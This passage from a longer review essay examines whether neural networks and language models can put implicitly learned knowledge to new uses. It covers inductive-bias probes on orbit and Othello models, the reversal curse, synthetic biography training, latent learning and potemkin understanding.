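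Dennett suggests that redescription starts when other people talk to the child and she picks up the habit of commenting on what she does. In most simulations, the researcher starts it instead. Chaix-Eichel, Dagar and colleagues (2022), in *From implicit learning to explicit representations*, trained a network to steer a simulated robot around a figure-of-eight maze, turning left and right alternately. Two classifiers could predict the next turn without error from the network's activations, but were right only 57 and 43 percent of the time from the robot's sensor readings.

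The network contained information about its next turn but could not use it to follow a different sequence, such as two left turns and then two right turns. To make that possible, Chaix-Eichel and colleagues trained another version with two extra inputs, which they used to signal which way to go. They supplied these signals themselves rather than taking them from the classifiers, so nothing in the system turned the information it already had into a usable form.

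Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues (2020), in *DREAM Architecture*, built redescription into a robot's design. One loop carries out behaviour the robot has already learned, and another learns new behaviour. A slower loop builds new ways of representing the robot's situation and possible actions, so that the robot can handle tasks its designers did not foresee. The robot does more of the redescription itself, although the designers still divide the process into stages and supply some initial representations.

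McClelland makes the same objection to the work from his own laboratory. Lampinen decided that the network should turn winning into losing and set up the training that made it do so. Karmiloff-Smith thought that learners redescribe their knowledge actively, without anyone telling them to. McClelland believes people have this ability, but in 2021 he wrote that no existing network architecture had captured it.

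Language models now often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and no experimenter chooses those steps. This would partly answer McClelland's objection if writing the steps let the model apply knowledge in a new way, when previously it could use that knowledge only to do the task.

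## Transfer tests: whether an accurate predictor has a theory of its domain

A network that has learned the laws of a domain should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on those laws. One mark of a theory is that it can be used on new problems, and testing for this can distinguish between two networks that predict equally well. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton's laws explained the orbits, and physicists could also apply them to other things, such as tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network trained only to predict orbits learns anything like Newton's laws.

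### How the inductive bias probe works

A few examples don't determine how a learner should treat new cases, because many functions fit them. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to learn from such examples. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a world model, meaning an internal representation of the domain's states and laws, should learn functions of those states. In the board game Othello, for example, the state is the position on the board, so the network should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position by different moves.

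To test this, the experimenter chooses a candidate world model and gives each of its states a random label, 0 or 1. The network trains briefly on a small set of labelled inputs and then labels inputs it has not seen. The experimenter repeats this with 100 such datasets, starting from the original network each time. There is often no correct label for a new input, so the probe ignores accuracy and checks which inputs get the same label as each other. It uses two measures:

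R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Here φ(x) is the state that the candidate model assigns to input x, and m(x) is the label the network gives x after fine-tuning. P is the probability across datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how well the network respects states, by giving the same label to inputs in the same state. D-IB measures how well it distinguishes states, by giving different labels to inputs in different states.

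Suppose inputs a and b lead to one state, and c and d lead to another. We can fine-tune a network once for each of the four ways to label the two states, and after each run write down its labels for a, b, c and d in order.

| Network | States labelled 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the two states | 0000 | 0011 | 1100 | 1111 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Treats c like a and b | 0000 | 0001 | 1110 | 1111 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
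| Always answers 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 1 | 0 |

For the network that treats c like a and b, the labels of a and b match all four times, but those of c and d match only twice, so R-IB is 6/8. The four pairs from different states give 16 comparisons, of which 12 match, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16 = 1/4.

Even the ideal network has a D-IB of 0.5, because two states get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect. A network that guesses at random also averages 0.5 on D-IB in this example, so a high D-IB means little unless R-IB is high too.

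Planets' positions and speeds vary continuously, so two orbits rarely share a state exactly. For orbits, the probe therefore measures, across the datasets, how well the network's answer for one input predicts its answer for another. It compares the result with that of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true states.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. The training data contained 20 billion tokens, the individual items in the sequences. Half the sequences recorded positions every week and half every six months. The simulation followed Newton's laws but left out the planets' small pull on one another. They also divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins, so that the network could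 predict a position by choosing bins.

The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The table compares their mean squared error with that of two crude methods.

| Steps ahead | Guess the orbit's average position | Guess the previous position | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 × 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10⁻² | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
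| 100 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ | 4.0 × 10⁻² | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The network did badly on the probe, in which the researchers fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple combinations of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points. It predicted the forces poorly, whereas an oracle that averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar true states predicted them well.

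For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict only the size of the force, on about 10,000 solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. The search found these formulas in five samples of predictions:

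| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, but that probably reads too much into the formulas, because all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. Three of the formulas omit distance, so they can't describe a force that changes as a planet moves. When no short formula fits well, a search can return almost any formula. The safer conclusion is that the predictions follow no simple law. That still counts heavily against the network, because the same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

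The oracle received the masses while the network had to infer them, so the comparison may seem unfair. A planet's mass is hard to infer because it hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier star. To help the network, the researchers added two labelled forces from every test system to the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion around their common centre reveals both masses. The search then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled each planet's forces by its largest one, which removes the masses, so unknown masses can't explain the poor results there.

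### Legal moves instead of board positions

The researchers ran the same probe on two simpler domains. In the first, a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions, and the network receives only the moves. The second was Othello, where the network receives the moves of 20 million games. They trained five kinds of network on each domain. The networks' top prediction was a legal move every time on the five-position line and at least 99.2 percent of the time in Othello.

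The probe scores were well below perfect. On the line, the best network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. It scored 0.782 on R-IB and 0.921 on D-IB, while the transformer scored 0.483 and 0.677. In Othello, the networks trained on the game scored from 0.563 to 0.703 on R-IB and from 0.610 to 0.797 on D-IB. A transformer that learned each small dataset from random weights, without first training on the game, scored 0.708 and 0.843. After training on millions of games, the transformer scored 0.703 and 0.624, so training had made it worse at telling boards apart.

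The trained transformer had the most trouble telling apart boards that allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues found that its D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. All five kinds of network showed this difference, both in Othello and on the line, where the three middle positions allow the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to predict the whole board, the predicted board often had wrong squares but still allowed the right set of legal moves.

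Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, attribute this to how the training signal reaches the network. An error on the next move directly trains the network to represent only the squares that affect that move. The network can still learn about the other squares indirectly, because later predictions draw on earlier activations and the same weights process every move. Rofin and colleagues estimated how much each part of the signal contributed to representing a square. The direct contribution was clearly positive for squares that mattered to the next move (a 95 percent interval of 2.85 to 12.38) but not for the others (−4.69 to 2.74).

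The networks had still learned a good deal about the board. Vafa and colleagues also trained them to predict which player had more pieces. The transformer trained on Othello games got 95.6 percent right, against 75.4 percent for one that started from random weights. A network can apparently have useful knowledge of the board that does not show in the labels it produces after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

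It is also unclear how well the probe predicts success on such tasks. Vafa and colleagues combine the two scores into a ratio, which their main text gives as R-IB/(1 − D-IB). They report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 using this ratio, but don't give their signs. By that formula, the simplest recurrent network has the best score of the five models trained on games, but it has the lowest accuracy on all three board tasks they tried.

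### A network that fits ellipses and one that encodes forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had not learned Newton's laws. They first examined how the network represents the bins. Each bin has its own vector, and before training the vectors for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

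The original network had learned only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues tried to read each coordinate as a weighted sum of the entries in the network's bin vectors, and got an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network can't work out distances from such a poor map, let alone forces.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the network could not have predicted positions so accurately if its later layers confused nearby bins. Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store a better map in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum. In Kirsh's terms, the locations may have been in the network but required too much computation to be used in the new task.

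In tests on simple waves, they found that the map improved with more data and got worse with more bins:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times as much training data.

They could avoid the problem by giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Without bins, small errors build up because each prediction becomes part of the next input, and a simulated planet can end up in the sun or fly off into space. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, it was more accurate than the best network with bins, whatever the amount of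 training data.

They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and tested how well they could read from its activations the force on the planet and properties of the ellipse, such as its length, width and direction.

| Positions available to the network | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Last 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

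The two networks can both predict well because a planet alone with its star follows the same path whether we describe it by an ellipse or by a force. Newton's laws give its next position approximately as:

r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ − (Δt)² × GM × r₂/d³

Here r₁ and r₂ are its last two positions relative to the star, r₃ is the next one, d is its current distance from the star, Δt is the time between positions and GM is the strength of the star's pull. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. A network with 100 positions can instead find the ellipse that passes through them and continue along it. The two methods would give different predictions if a second star came close. Someone using Newton's method could add the second star's pull to the formula, but the old ellipse would no longer fit.

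The network with 100 positions also predicted better over long stretches. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greater resistance to noise, probably because the formula amplifies errors. If r₁ and r₂ each contain an independent error of the same size, the error in 2r₂ − r₁ is about 2.2 times as large. Fitting an ellipse to many positions averages such errors out. Anyone choosing between these networks by accuracy alone would therefore pick the one whose method is more like Kepler's.

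Liu and colleagues say the network limited to two positions discovered Newtonian forces, but they gave it a lot of help. The limit builds in a consequence of Newton's laws. The limit also works only because they gave every star the same pull. The stars in the original data had different masses, and two positions are not enough to work out how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls.

The high R² for the force is also partly unsurprising, because the formula can be rearranged to give the force in each direction as roughly a weighted sum of three positions. A probe could therefore read the force from any accurate network that retains its two input positions and computes the next one. The size of the force is better evidence because it is not such a weighted sum. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the transfer test, so they didn't establish that their network would learn a new task about forces more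 easily.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained similar transformers to predict orbits, then fine-tuned them with 25 labelled forces per orbit. They scored how closely the predicted direction of the force agreed with the true one, where 1 means the directions match and 0 means they are at right angles. An ordinary network scored 0.337 on average. A network that predicted the planet's movement relative to its star, and also learned how its own activations should change as the planet moved, scored 0.544. This second network had received no labelled forces before fine-tuning.

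This is a clear improvement, but 0.544 still corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, and it comes from a single training run. As in the study by Liu and colleagues, better prediction did not go with better knowledge of forces. In predicting orbits, a network with more geometry built into it had less than half the position error of the network that learned forces best (0.063 against 0.140).

### What the test assumes

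The experimenter has to choose which theory to test for, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A low score suggests that the network doesn't generalise according to the chosen states, but it doesn't show what the network uses instead. The researchers found the bias towards legal moves only because they thought to test for it.

R-IB and D-IB can't always distinguish two theories, either. If every star has the same pull, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine its velocity. Newton's and Kepler's descriptions therefore group inputs into states in the same way, so a network that had learned either one perfectly would get the same scores. The orbit version of the probe could separate them, because its labels were simple combinations of Newton's quantities, which a network that stored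 ellipses would have to calculate first. A low score on that version may therefore mean that the information is hard to use rather than absent.

Comparing several theories makes a test less dependent on any one of them. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for curves. It compares a language model's guesses with those of several statistical models, each based on different assumptions about the curve, and finds the one that makes the guesses most probable. This method can still only select from the candidates included in the comparison.

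Using the probe also means assuming that fine-tuning reveals a bias the network already had, but fine-tuning changes the weights. With 10 labelled examples, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363. With 500, they were 0.578 and 0.853. Training for longer on the same 100 examples made much less difference. The measured inductive bias therefore depends on how many examples are used, and is not a fixed property of the network.

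Fine-tuning may also find a shortcut that bypasses knowledge the network has, or build knowledge it didn't have. Comparing the network with one that starts from random weights helps to detect knowledge built during fine-tuning, but does less to rule out a shortcut.

Instead of fine-tuning a language model on examples, researchers can put them in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages. Their biases were similar, but often became less similar as the number of examples grew. A result from one method may therefore not hold for the other.

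### Tests on large language models

In a small experiment, Vafa and colleagues prompted three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the size of the force at the rest. They did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the five solar systems were poor.

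Newton's law surely appeared many times in all three models' training text, so the difficulty was more likely in applying it. The format may also have contributed, because each model had to write 450 predictions in one answer. In Vafa and colleagues' example prompt, the planet's distance from the sun changes by only about 5 percent, so someone who knew no physics could have got close by drawing a smooth curve through the ten known values.

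In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested models on structures that could not have appeared in training. The researchers assigned ordinary words to the places on a hidden grid or line. For a grid, the model received the words in the order of a random walk, so each word was next to the previous one on the grid. For a line, it received pairs of neighbouring words. It was then given examples of a rule, such as moving two places down, and had to apply the rule to a new word.

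As the models read more of the sequence, their internal representations of the words came to reflect the layout. Yet the open models, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, reached only about 40 percent accuracy on a grid of 16 words. Some exceeded 75 percent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Some of them did much better than the open models when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models reached the maximum score on grids when the prompt described the layout. They could also usually tell from a random walk that the words formed a grid, though this did not require knowing where each word was.

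Models can do better if they first see how to use such a structure. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put worked examples before the question. Each example had its own random walk, with the words in different places, and showed the rule applied correctly. The examples improved the accuracy of nine models from seven families, and they helped even when they used a layout of a different shape.

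The examples did not make the layout easier to read from the models' activations. But when Matsutani and colleagues removed the information about the layout, the answers worsened more with the examples than without them. The models had apparently represented the layout all along and relied on it more when given the examples. A failed transfer test can therefore underestimate what a model is able to do with its knowledge.

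The main finding from small networks partly carries over to large language models. They can represent the structure behind a sequence but fail to use it on a new task, although the right examples reduce the problem. It is less clear whether they have theories of the domains they learned about in training. The grid experiments tested structure that the models picked up from a single prompt, and the experiment on forces was too small to settle the question.

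## Tests of whether learned facts can be used in new forms

Individual facts are easier to test than laws of motion. A researcher can invent a fact, train a language model on it in one form and then ask for it in another. If the fact has become explicit knowledge, the model should be able to use it whatever form the question takes.

### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented facts about fictitious celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on 30 facts stated with the name before the description and 30 with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that all kept the name and description in the same order. They then asked the model about every fact in both directions.

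| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

The 50 percent is low partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Larger models did no better, and adding other facts in both orders to show that such statements are reversible didn't help. But GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so the difficulty is not with the logic.

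The key-value memory that Meng and colleagues described suggests how this could happen. Suppose a weight matrix stores one fact by linking a key *k*, which stands for Barrington, to a value *v*, which stands for her film:

W = vkᵀ, so Wk = v(kᵀk) = v

Here *k* has length 1. To get from the film back to Barrington, the network would have to multiply by the transposed matrix, because Wᵀv is a multiple of *k*. But it only multiplies by *W*, and Wv = v(kᵀv), which is close to zero if *k* and *v* are nearly orthogonal. The matrix contains the information needed for the reverse answer, but the network can't use it to give that answer. Real models are more complicated, but their knowledge can be implicit in the same way.

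Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it succeeded 79 percent of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even with ten tries at each question. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This comparison is less controlled than the one with invented facts, because the researchers tested only parents whom GPT-4 had already named and couldn't check how often its training text mentioned each pair in each order.

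A fair test also needs a relation that can be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B does not always produce a valid statement. For example, a tulip is a flower, but a model that concluded that a flower is a tulip would be making a different mistake from failing to reverse a valid relation.

### What fixes the reversal curse

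Most remedies change the training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored 0. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved answers to reverse questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues added specially designed training data. Their model, with a billion weights, then answered 50 percent of reverse questions, compared with almost none when trained only on the forward facts.

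In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on text in both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. It concluded that the models had understood inverse relations and that the order of the training text had caused the reversal failures.

A model that answers in both directions may still store the fact as two separate pieces of knowledge. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in from the text on either side. These methods helped with reverse questions only if training had required the model to predict the name that the reverse question asks for. Measurements of internal representations suggested that the models stored the two directions separately. Such a model is more like Lena with an extra item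 on her list than like Carol, and its second form came from training.

Newer models can partly make up for weak recall by reasoning before they answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested facts that models had apparently stored, and found that reasoning improved GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), reasoning raised the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts for every model and question set tested, and less capable models gained more.

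A model could try to answer a reverse question by suggesting possible answers and checking each in the direction it knows. For example, it could think of several actors and recall who their mothers are. A typist does something similar when she finds a key by typing the letter. The model can then use the fact in that answer, but the way its weights store the fact hasn't changed, so it would have to repeat the process next time.

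Models also don't always reason in the most useful way. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step improved its recall by a little over one point on two sets of general-knowledge questions. The gain is small, but the instruction shouldn't have helped if the model was already making the best use of its reasoning. Further training with rewards also improved recall.

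### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

A fact can change form in ways other than order. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model could answer questions about facts it had learned from prose. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving date and place of birth, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people. They then tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

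With one biography per person, always in the same order, the models memorised the text but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in different wordings and sentence orders, they answered more than 96.6 percent correctly. Larger models and longer training could not make up for the lack of variety. Both figures come from *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), which continues the study.

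Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. When the biographies varied, the models encoded nearly all of a person's details in their activations for the person's name. Without variation, the models spread the information over the other words of the biography. This is understandable, because by the time a model has to predict the employer, the date and place of birth have already appeared. There are at least 6.7 million combinations of these for 100,000 people, so the model can usually identify the person without using the name. But a question gives it only the name.

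This result came mostly from changes to the training data. The researchers rewrote and shuffled the text so that the name was the only reliable clue. But when they varied the biographies of only some people, whom they called celebrities, the models also became much better at answering questions about people with a single biography. The models must have carried over some of what they learned from the varied texts, so their own generalization contributed at least modestly.

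Adding the questions earlier also helped. Models trained on all the biographies together with questions about half the people correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test, because the models first learned the answers to the questions and only later connected them with the biographies.

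### Naming what scattered examples have in common

In both of these studies, the training text stated the facts outright. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on examples that only implied a fact, then asked the models to state it. One task gave code names to five well-known cities, so Paris might be "City 50337".

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the distances and directions between the code-named cities and known ones. One example might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which would put the city somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows the possibilities to two points, and a third shows which of them is Paris. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a short distance could not reveal the answer, and added noise so that the model could not match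 the numbers to distances it had memorised.

They fine-tuned ten versions of GPT-3.5, each on 25,225 such examples. The models' predictions of distances to faraway cities were off by 283 kilometres on average. The researchers then asked the models which city the code name stood for, without giving any distances in the prompt or letting them write out their reasoning. The models named the right city 56 percent of the time. When asked to choose a food eaten there from a list that also included foods from neighbouring countries, they assigned the right one a probability of 57 percent.

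The training examples contained only distances and directions, but the models could name the cities and combine this with what they knew about food. These answers are good evidence that a model can turn what it learns in one form into another without being asked. They meet the strongest standard for explicit knowledge, though the models succeeded only a little more than half the time.

Results were more mixed on the other tasks:

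- GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. It could write correct definitions in the programming language Python for most of them, but had trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition. When it had to apply one function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percent. After separate training on another set of functions, which added or subtracted larger constants, it did well even on unusual ones such as x + 883.
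- Models learned from single coin flips how biased a coin was. They were not very accurate at stating the bias, but the probabilities they gave distinguished coins that landed heads 70 and 80 percent of the time in 22 of 24 cases.
- When the examples came from a mixture of two functions and had no code names, GPT-3.5 identified the functions more often than the baseline but still did poorly.

The models could also work out a function's input from its output, although they had only seen pairs in the other order. Treutlein and colleagues think the reversal curse did not apply because the models already knew how to invert such functions. (Lampinen and McClelland's system could also transform a task into its opposite, but only after training on such transformations.)

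This suggests a more modest interpretation of the success with cities. GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris, including its location, and could already use that knowledge to answer questions. Fine-tuning may only have needed to connect a new code name to that knowledge. The weak results for the mixture of functions fit this interpretation, since there was no name to connect. The model would still have done some re-encoding itself, but it would mainly have recognised something familiar rather than built a new concept. Later work used a similar method to test whether models can describe behaviour they learned in training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions models that learned to take risks and could report that they were risky.

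### Knowledge that works in the prompt but not from memory

When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of using them for training, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. By contrast, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent learning* that their models could use information in the prompt in ways they could not after training on it.

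Lampinen and colleagues took the idea of latent learning from research on rats in the 1920s to 1940s. A rat that was neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but if it was hungry or thirsty later, it hurried to the right place. It had learned where they were before it had any use for the information. Lampinen and colleagues predicted that language models would usually fail to do this. In their example, a model trains on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" followed by a question about whom Plato taught.

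| Question | With the sentence in the prompt | After training, without the sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Can answer | Can answer |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Can answer | Usually can't answer |

One test of whether a model can reverse facts it has learned used invented relations between 1,000 entities. A model trained from scratch on 20,000 statements and the reverses of 19,800 of them got almost none of the remaining 200 reversals right, although it could work out a reversal when the original statement was in the prompt.

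Another test used codebooks, each of which translated the same 40 symbols into others. For some codebooks, a few of the translations appeared in the definition but never in the messages the model practised encoding. The model could encode new messages when shown the definition. Without seeing it, the model almost always failed on messages made up of symbols it had not practised with that codebook, even though it could recite the definition.

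The difference from Treutlein and colleagues' results may come from what the training rewards. A model can predict distances from City 50337 much better if it represents where the city is, so training on distances rewards learning the information needed for the later questions. Practice with a codebook doesn't reward connecting an unused translation with encoding. The Othello networks had a similar weakness with squares that didn't affect the next move.

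Lampinen and colleagues reduced the problem by putting a relevant training document back into the prompt, usually along with some irrelevant ones. The models then did very well on the missing reversals and the unpractised translations. But the researchers chose the relevant document, so the models did not have to find it. A model also has to learn how to use such documents. When training did not include documents with both a statement and its reverse, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12 percent. Without similar examples for the codebooks, accuracy on the unpractised translations was about 6 percent.

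Retrieval helped less in a simulated maze, where an agent had practised going to 15 objects and had only passed 5 others on the way. It found those five more often with retrieved memories, but still much less often than the 15 it had practised finding. The study by Lepori and colleagues also suggests that retrieval has limits, because the open models they tested had trouble using new meanings from the prompt even to predict the next word.

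Retrieval lets a more flexible process work on a record of the original experience, without re-encoding what is in the weights. This is closer to Abrahamsen's account of how Paloma uses her old drawing routine than to Karmiloff-Smith's redescription. Simple association can also produce the right answer without retrieval or redescription. A model that has learned that other birds have wings may attribute wings to eagles too, even if the statement about eagles was missing from its training. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced such associative clues, their models did worse both with and without retrieval.

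### Stating a concept and misapplying it

A model can also report knowledge that it fails to apply. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of GPT-4o, which correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines did not rhyme. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

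They argue that we accept a correct definition as evidence that a person understands haikus because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, and almost anyone who is confused would also get the definition wrong. If language models misunderstand concepts in other ways, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that they understand.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, their failure rates were 0.55 at classifying examples, 0.40 at producing examples and 0.40 at editing them. The researchers doubled the classification figure so that guessing would score 1, which means the models classified about 27.5 percent of the examples wrongly.

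*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculates the three rates as 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20. But Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the classification scores in their results, so halving the other two probably makes the models look better than they were. The post's objection that there was no human baseline is stronger. The researchers checked only informally that people who understood a concept would not make the same mistakes. Some of the psychology examples came from Reddit posts about whether someone was overreacting, and people who understand a bias could disagree about whether a post shows it.

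The researchers also tested each model's consistency by asking it to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it separately whether the result was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 still had failure rates of 0.47 at classifying and 0.52 at editing. Contradictory ideas about a concept therefore can't explain all the failures. At least some models seem to have been consistent but wrong, or to have done worse on other people's examples than on their own.

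In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered them and graded the answers. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting rate of 0.62 a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because any disagreement between the answer and the grade must involve a mistake. But the mistake could be a calculation slip, which doesn't show that the model misunderstands the concept. The researchers also asked for slightly wrong answers, to check that the model would not approve everything. If the model accidentally wrote a correct answer and then graded it as correct, that would also count against the model.

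People can also state a principle and fail to apply it, as the children in Hennessy's work did with arithmetic. So such failures alone do not show that models misunderstand concepts in ways no human would. Testing people who had just given correct definitions would show whether models fail unusually often. The models' definitions are weak evidence of re-encoding, because their training text probably contains most of these definitions many times in different wordings. As with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, such variety could make a definition easy to recall without giving the model practice in applying it.

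## Measurements inside networks: information that is present, readable and used

The tests so far mainly measured networks' answers. Inside a network, a piece of information such as the position on an Othello board can be present, readable or used. It is present if the activations determine it, however hard it would be to work out. It is readable if a simple probe can extract it. The network uses it if changing it in the activations changes the network's behaviour to match.

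Information isn't explicit just because a probe can read it, since the probe is the researcher's tool, not one of the network's own processes. Even information the network uses isn't necessarily explicit, because only one procedure may be using it.

### The exclusive-or of two bits

Suppose two units in a network each hold an independent random bit, 0 or 1. The exclusive-or (XOR) of the bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The two bits together determine the XOR, but either bit alone is no help in guessing it.

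A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. A two-layer probe has a layer of units in between, so it can first calculate the sum of the bits and how far that sum exceeds 1, then subtract twice the excess from the sum.

| First bit | Second bit | XOR | Linear probe's probability of a 1 | Two-layer probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
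| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The usual training penalises a probe for giving the right answer a low probability. Under that penalty, the linear probe can do no better than 50 percent in every case, so it is right half the time, while the two-layer probe is always right. (If we counted only right answers, some choices of weights would get three of the four cases right, but none would get all four.)

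Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined information relative to a class of readers:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

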